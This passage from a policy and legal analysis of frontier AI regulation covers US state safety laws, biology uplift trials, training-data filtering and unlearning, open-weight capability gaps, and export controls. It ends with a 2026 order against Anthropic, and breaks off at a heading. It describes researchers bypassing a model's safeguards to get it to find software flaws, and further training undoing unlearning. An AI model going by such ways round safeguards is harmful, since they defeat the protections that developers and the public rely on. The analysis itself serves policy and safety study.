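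| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a filing with the state | Signed; in force from January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Duties and enforcement powers in effect |

### "Expert-level assistance" in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), a bill from February 2026, would have used California's definition of catastrophic risk. It would have required a large developer's safety plan to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out, and barred the developer from using or deploying a model that posed such a risk.

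The bill apparently stalled. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) shows no recorded vote by mid-May, when the Senate moved a committee deadline to May 22. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on July 6. Crowell & Moring report that SB 315 keeps the phrase "expert-level" and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits from January 2028. No other state requires such audits. The firm's list of obligations does not include a ban on releasing unsafe models.

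SB 3261 illustrates how a capability rule can depend on information. Suppose a company discovers before release that its model will coach a novice through making a biological weapon, creating an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The bill would have forbidden the company to deploy the model. Like a typical capability rule, it would have bound the developer, applied before anyone asked the model a question, and covered only models above a compute threshold. But deployment would have been unlawful because of what the model could tell someone, and the company could have complied by filtering those answers.

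SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also hybrids, with weaker consequences. Their compute trigger doesn't depend on subject matter, but the weapons clause determines what a developer has to study, describe and report. A company challenging a release ban like the one in SB 3261 would focus on the weapons clause and argue that it restricts speech by topic. The ban on models that escape human control would be much harder to challenge, because that danger doesn't depend on a person reading anything.

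None of these laws defines "expert-level assistance". The phrase could refer to the difficulty of the material, in which case an advanced textbook would qualify even though most novices couldn't use it. On that reading, patiently correcting a beginner's mistakes might not qualify, even though it could help much more. The phrase could instead mean the kind of help an expert would give, which better fits the laws' focus on contributing to deaths. A legislature could avoid the ambiguity by referring directly to uplift, but a developer would then have to measure it.

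### Information that is already public

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information that people could have obtained without the model. In SB 1047, the information had to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. In SB 53, the public has to be able to get it "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, which is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model of any size. SB 53's exclusion was copied in New York and in SB 3261.

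For example, suppose a man asks a model about a poisoning attack from decades ago. The model summarises an official report on a government website about how investigators think the attackers prepared. If he later poisons more than 50 people and the summary helped him, the exclusion would apply under both texts, because anyone could have read the same account in the report.

If he also describes his failed attempts, and the model works out what went wrong and adapts the next steps to his equipment, neither exclusion covers the answer. The scientific facts behind it may all be in a library, but no public source contains a diagnosis of his particular failure.

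The difference has limited consequences under SB 53. If the poisonings resulted from the diagnosis, and the diagnosis amounted to expert-level assistance, the developer would have to report them as a critical safety incident. If they resulted only from the summary, the developer probably would not have to. SB 53 doesn't make the developer liable to the victims in either case. The difference mattered more under SB 1047, because it helped determine whether the developer could release the model at all.

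The two exclusions also treat some intermediate cases differently.

| The model's answer | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a public document that only a specialist could find | Probably not excluded | Probably excluded |
| Combines facts from dozens of public sources into one guide | Arguable | Probably not excluded |
| Repeats what people can get only from smaller AI models | Probably excluded, if the smaller model is outside the law | Not excluded, if the smaller model is general-purpose |

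The guide is the most important of these cases because language models are very good at combining scattered information. It resembles Morland's article in the *Progressive* case. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that an ordinary person could find each fact in the guide. That argument is harder to make under SB 53, which refers to a similar "form", because no single source resembles the guide. SB 53 is better drafted on this point, but its exclusion also covers an answer copied from an obscure archive that the attacker would never have found.

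These exclusions help a state defend its law, because a challenger can't as easily complain that the state restricts AI models while leaving libraries free to supply the same text. But the exclusions also require someone to compare a model's answers with everything already published, which is the kind of judgment about content that a capability rule is supposed to avoid. The result of that comparison may also change over time. If a user posts a model's weapon instructions on a public website, SB 53 does not make clear whether the source is now the website or still the model.

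The EU act has no such exclusion, but it requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. This may have a similar effect, since a risk from information that anyone can find with a search engine is hardly specific to the most advanced models.

### The case for a power to block release

Disclosure laws do little about a company that honestly reports a danger and releases the model anyway, or that misjudges the danger. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that early government action on AI was at least a year behind the technology. He expected biological risks to soon follow the cyber risks of models like Mythos, with serious risks from AI autonomy possibly coming not long after. He proposed in the essay, which Lawfare quoted, that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found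 unacceptable risks.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

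The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. It contrasts the plan with a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which an outside evaluator would assess models but could not block their deployment. The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, because a regulator can ground an aircraft after a fault appears but nobody can recall published weights. A company can withdraw access to a closed model, so a power to act after release, like the EU's, would achieve more of the same purpose for closed models.

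Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that accusation because they exempt most small competitors. But a company approaching the thresholds would face a costly new process that Anthropic could more easily afford.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected on more practical grounds. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that companies would press for quick approval before each release, and the assessments could easily become rushed. A model can also do harm before its release if staff misuse it or an adversary steals it. Toner would prefer regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. SB 53 has a similar requirement for quarterly summaries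 of the risks from internal use, but each company writes its own.

Some members of Congress have considered going further than the states. A September draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An earlier House draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A separate bill, listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress requires federal approval of AI products before release, for reasons including safety, privacy and civil rights.

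By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so the Senate draft could replace California's disclosure duties with a federal licensing power. The House draft could suspend the state rules without creating a power to block a model. As of early December, neither draft had displaced the state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks November's elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

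### Constitutional limits on approval and secrecy

Mark and Scher examine a system in which a developer would need government approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They think courts would probably uphold such a system as an administrative prior restraint, even if the First Amendment protects models or their outputs. Such restraints can be lawful if they have safeguards like those in *Freedman*.

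This is plausible, but much would depend on the statute's wording. A power to block models that pose "unacceptable risks" would be as open-ended as the export rules in *Bernstein* unless Congress defined the risks and provided for prompt judicial review. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would be a reasonable start. *Freedman* also requires quick decisions, which makes Toner's concern about rushed assessments harder to resolve. A court might not give a regulator the months it might need to test whether a model helps novices with biology.

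Mark and Scher see larger obstacles in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance, so the president probably couldn't create a general licensing system from existing statutes. Even with a new statute, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI. They also advise Congress to specify when a developer becomes entitled to approval, because after that point the government would owe the developer a fair procedure before denying it approval.

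Disclosure laws also carry some constitutional risk, because the First Amendment limits what a state can make people say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to express opinions about catastrophe. California would answer that it is asking for facts about the safety of a commercial product. That seems the better description of test results, but it is less clearly right for a company's judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

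Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend than licensing models. Weights may or may not be speech, but a paper that explains a training method is written for people to read, and the First Amendment plainly covers it. Mark and Scher call a classification scheme for such work a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That standard comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

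A paper on training would rarely meet that standard, because someone would first have to use the method to build a model, and someone else would then have to misuse that model. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for secrecy, but no appellate court has upheld the Act's born-secret rule, and AI research has far more civilian uses than bomb design.

The difficulty of keeping research secret also weakens laws based on compute. If a published method cut the compute needed for training by 90%, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to build a model that once needed 10²⁶, and SB 53 would no longer cover it. Legislators would have to lower the threshold, which would bring in more companies, or replace it with one based on capability, which Anthropic suggests may eventually make sense.

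## Measuring a dangerous capability and removing it

A law triggered by capability instead of compute works only if someone can measure what a model can do. If the law also requires developers to hold back dangerous models, the burden on them will be much smaller if they can remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest. Much of the research on both problems concerns biology, where results differ greatly between people working at a computer and people working in a laboratory.

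### Benchmarks and red-teaming

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the top-scoring model correctly answered 43.8% of the laboratory troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, while virologists answering within their own specialities got 22.1% right. A regulator could run such a test on every new model and compare the scores.

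A high score can be misleading. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where random guessing would score 25%. Comparisons with experts also depend on the conditions the experts worked under. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well models use protein-design software, compares them with 11 researchers who had one, four and two hours for the three tasks and could not use AI. Experts who had a week and could consult colleagues might do much better.

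Low scores can mislead too, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another set of biology tasks, corrects for refusals and marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts. A law that relies on benchmarks should therefore require developers to test a version of the model without refusal training or filters.

In red-teaming, people pose as attackers and test how much the model helps them. A specialist can ask follow-up questions and recognise a dangerous answer that no benchmark tests for. Red-teaming can prove that a model can give hazardous help, but not that a beginner could get the same help, because the specialist knows what to ask and notices mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that, for the same reason, people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete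 novices do.

Neither method measures uplift unless it includes a comparison group. The research institute RAND added one to a red-team exercise and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. In a trial of 100 people, OpenAI compared those using GPT-4 and the internet with those using the internet alone, and found at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. Both studies assessed only what people wrote and did not test whether they could carry it out.

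### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 people had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Over eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

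Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, they combined all the tasks and estimated that having a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modestly lower chance of success to more than double the chance.

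This result is good evidence against a very large effect for these novices and these models, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

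Part of the difficulty came from how people used the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and users are gaining experience.

The trial was easier than a real attack because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but harder because they could not ask another person for help or study at home. Most of them used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and all of these models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

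### Newer trials

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

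The two trials suggest that a lack of knowledge is not the main thing that stops beginners in the lab. A law triggered by benchmark scores could therefore restrict a biology model well before the model helped anyone make a weapon. The results are less reassuring about hacking, which is done at a computer and requires no lab work.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the AI company Reflection ran in late 2026. Reflection asked 20 people to write plans for a hypothetical task involving a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten used an early version of Reflection's Beam model, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could already download. The participants didn't know which model they had, and no one tested their plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

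That conclusion goes further than the evidence. All 20 participants had a model, so the trial could show only whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. Reflection also cites the small sample and one extreme result, but these make the effect uncertain and don't show that there was none.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is useful to a developer because it shows whether releasing Beam would add to what attackers already have. But if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, a series of small increases in capability could add up to a large one that no single trial detects. California's SB 53 avoids this by not counting foundation models as a source of already public information.

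Government research on how much AI helps with hands-on laboratory work is at an early stage. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, funded *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). OpenAI provided access to its o1 model and a version of ChatGPT that handles images. Hong and colleagues place the study among those that were very small, short, or both.

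Recruitment is one obstacle to larger studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared an unreleased model with the internet on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear problems. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams of non-experts. A regulator would struggle to recruit on that scale before every model release.

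### Filtering the training data

If tests find a dangerous ability, the most thorough remedy may be to train a model that never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text with most documents related to biological threats removed.

A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. It flagged fewer than 10% of documents, and the strictest version of the method discarded them all. In a milder version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share of that data removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

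The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of hazardous knowledge. They kept some ability on a multiple-choice version of the test, perhaps because they could still exploit patterns in the answer options. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning hardly changed.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. They concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to train a model this much could probably train it further. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless substitute they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

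The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. They performed well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore retrieve much of the information it lacks, wherever the facts are public. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a document could read it themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need help understanding the document, and language models are good at explaining.

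A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could offer everyone the filtered model and connect the model to a library of dual-use documents only for trusted users. Scientists would then lose much less. This would not work for an open-weight model, because it depends on the company controlling access.

These results come from small models that were not competitive even for their size. The study can't show whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the general science it had kept.

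### Unlearning and the cost of removal

Retraining a large model is very expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which adjusts a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal calculations while ordinary text does not. On ordinary tests, this worked about as well as filtering the training data. It also made the models worse at using hazardous passages that someone supplied, so the two methods complement each other.

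But unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. Further training can quickly undo circuit breaking, even when the new text has nothing to do with biology. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this did little to suppress the hazardous knowledge and sometimes raised the scores.

For a closed model, unlearning may still be a useful extra safeguard, since users can't retrain the weights. For an open-weight model, a law should not accept unlearning as proof that a capability is gone unless the developer has tested the model after further training.

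Removing dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge, because the same facts are used in medicine and in attacks. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to test whether filtering damaged the model's knowledge of harmless biology, but they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous test. Their finding of little collateral damage therefore doesn't cover the subjects where damage was most likely. A vaccine researcher would presumably notice the gaps in the model's knowledge. The keyword list was also very crude. In the last stage of training, the second check would have kept nearly half of the documents the list caught.

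Some dangerous abilities may be too general to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not on tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking probably isn't much like either. Finding flaws in software draws on ordinary programming skill, and a developer that removed that skill would lose one of the main reasons people pay for its models. Requiring developers to remove a dangerous ability before release is therefore more realistic for knowledge of pathogens than for hacking.

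### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think regulators and companies expect too much of the model itself. In a March 2024 essay quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), they argued that building a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Whether an answer does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, and an attacker can leave that information out of the request. For example, a charity or a fraudster may ask a model to make an email more persuasive. On this view, defences belong mostly outside the model, such as in email systems that catch fraud or laboratories that check who is ordering DNA.

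McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout and speed limits. Research on the most advanced AI models typically looks instead at what a model could do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb.

The uplift trials partly support this view. Language models helped novices far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, so no single number describes how dangerous a model is. A statute that refers to a model's "capability" has to specify who is using the model and with what equipment.

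*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but rejects their blanket conclusion. Some precautions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or setting, and choosing between them takes skill. The case for acting on the model is clearest when a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can reverse that, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The developer never learns the settings in which the model is used, so it has to decide before release, based on what the worst plausible user could do with the model.

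This reply is convincing for abilities that are both very dangerous and hard to defend against elsewhere. It is much weaker for the persuasive email, because removing the ability to write one would hurt nearly everyone and email systems can catch some of the fraud.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Even a well-designed restriction achieves little if an unrestricted model can soon do the same things. Several groups have estimated this delay by finding when a closed model first matched a given open-weight model's score. Epoch AI lists its findings on general ability in *Open-weight models*, and Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. AISI estimates the delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Epoch AI's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

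| Estimate | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 3, 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | December 3, 2026 | General | 177 days |

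These figures are rough. Raschka's gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Companies may also have had stronger models in private before they released any. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the hacking scores rest on only a few tests. The gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers may be training their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. None of the estimates measures how much models help with biological weapons.

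Still, they agree that the gap is a matter of months. A rule that restrains only the companies with the best closed models is unlikely to prevent a dangerous ability from spreading, but it can delay the spread, and the delay can be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders in April, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong hacking abilities and, in Anthropic's view, no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Barry's figures also put GLM-5.3 only slightly behind Mythos Preview.

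In biology it is harder to say what defenders would do with five months. They can't patch the human body as they would software, but governments could use the time to tighten screening of DNA orders.

A law that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would gain even less time. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo in early December 2026, so withholding Ergo would not have lowered the general ability of the best model that anyone could download. Withholding it might have mattered if Ergo was better at a particular skill, or if Chinese developers were learning from American releases.

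Exempting smaller developers creates a similar gap in coverage. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with the best models within a year. After that, a rule restricting access to the best models does little to limit who can use those capabilities.

The short gap between closed and open-weight models also limits how much uplift trials can inform a release decision. Active Site published its trial results about six months after its last laboratory session. If a similar trial found a serious danger in a closed model, an open-weight model might have caught up by the time the results were published.

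## Export control of weights, answers and access

An uplift trial takes months, but US export law lets the government act on the same day it becomes worried about a new model. The law covers information as well as goods, and officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Since January 2025 the government has applied the law to model weights and model access, and outside lawyers have argued that it already covers a model's answers.

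### How information becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List.

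Both sets of rules extend to knowledge. The 2018 act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary" (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The ITAR's term is "technical data", meaning information necessary to design, develop, operate or produce military equipment on the list. Under either definition, even dangerous information is covered only if it relates to an item the regulations cover.

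Sending such information abroad is an export. Sharing it inside the United States can be one too, because BIS treats a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, which lawyers call a deemed export. An American chip designer who shows controlled designs to a colleague from India may need a licence, even if both are in California. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a company can't apply the rule by location alone.

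A release has to reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that having only potential access to it is not a release.

Public information is mostly exempt, but the EAR and the ITAR define it differently. The EAR exclude "published" information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, including from a public website. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion applies only to information that reached the public through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries or university research of a kind ordinarily published. The same web page could therefore be exempt under the EAR but count as technical data under the ITAR.

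### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Weights fit export law fairly easily, because they are a file that one person can send to another. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added some of them to its control list through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created classification 4E091 for what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The classification applied to models trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, about the same threshold as in the state laws on frontier models.

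The rule also covered some cases in which no American developer sent a file abroad. Under its text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, cloud companies were to treat it as a red flag if certain foreign customers used their servers to train a model of this kind, because the customer would end up holding controlled weights.

BIS exempted open-weight models, which was consistent with the exclusion for published information. Oddly, a developer could have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign company but not to post them for the whole world, including China. By contrast, the encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged treated posting a program online as exporting it. The exemption probably spared BIS a similar lawsuit over weights. It was easier to defend when the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by more than the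 roughly three months that Raschka measured in December 2026.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the under secretary in charge of BIS told officials not to enforce it. 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many accounts instead date the rescission to the May 2025 announcement.

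### Answers as controlled technology

Export controls on a model's weights don't stop someone abroad from asking the model a question. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security that export law already covers the model's answer. The definitions of "technology" and "technical data" depend on what the information is for, not on who produced it. A schematic for a missile guidance system would be technical data whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. Their reading of the text seems right.

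The institute also tested whether models could produce such information. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items the ITAR cover. They asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of equipment on the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

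The institute acknowledges that this test was a proof of concept. It hasn't disclosed the categories, to avoid giving anyone a guide to evading the ITAR, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how sensitive the answers were. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. This matters for the legal conclusion as well as the danger, because a plausible but wrong specification is hardly "necessary" for producing anything. The legal conclusion is also a former analyst's opinion, not a State Department ruling.

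A company would naturally argue that its model's answers are already public because the model learned from public web pages. Khawam and Schnabel think this argument would often fail. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, much as Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. Some training data may not meet the legal definitions of public information. And a reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question. If it were, a company could free almost any information from control just by opening its model to the public.

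The EAR define the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States", which also points to the company. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could owe a penalty for an answer that none of its staff had seen, even if the user tricked the model into giving it. The government would not have to prove knowledge or intent, as it must under § 842(p), but export law applies only when the recipient is foreign. If an American company gives the same answer to an American in Ohio who is planning an attack, there is no export.

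To comply, the company would have to classify each answer as the model writes it. The same explanation might need no licence if a Canadian reads it in Canada, count as a deemed export if a South African reads it in the United States, and be forbidden if a Russian reads it in Russia. The company would also have to determine whether the explanation has already been published. Existing filters look for a few especially hazardous subjects, but the two sets of regulations together cover much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other dual-use engineering.

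Blocking every doubtful answer would avoid this work, but Chinese developers without comparable restrictions would still provide those answers. BIS can relax a control when foreigners can get the same item elsewhere, but it does so item by item, a procedure not designed for foreign models that can generate controlled information on many subjects. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept imperfect compliance, and take account of what foreign models can already do. This would be more workable, but also much more like an ordinary output rule with a short list of forbidden subjects. If courts treat answers as protected speech, requiring a licence for answers on those subjects would raise the same prior-restraint objection that succeeded in *Bernstein*.

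The problem is easier to manage inside an AI company, which knows its employees' nationalities. Foreign staff may work with unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards, and an answer from such a model could be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already handle such risks with technology control plans, under which they log who uses sensitive systems and screen those with access.

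### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations working on computer defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

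On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

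The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered foreign nationals in the United States but not Americans abroad. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. BIS has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

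The letter cited two legal authorities. One, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using the section to impose a worldwide requirement. It is hard to see how the section justifies excluding Canadians.

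The other authority, a provision of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This fits a new kind of AI model better, but the same section calls for consultation between agencies and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

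The two sides gave very different accounts of the safeguard failure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the failure exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they identified the same flaws.

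If those tests are right, this failure gave attackers no uplift, and they could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable was switched off. The government could still reasonably worry that the next failure would expose more of the underlying model's capabilities. But that worry would apply to any company with a similarly capable model, and the order named only one. The Cato Institute argued that if the government considers such restrictions lawful and necessary, it should apply them to other developers as well.

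There was also reason to suspect a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted for political reasons, but outsiders could not rule it out because the letter came without published criteria.

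### The partial restoration and the lifting of the order

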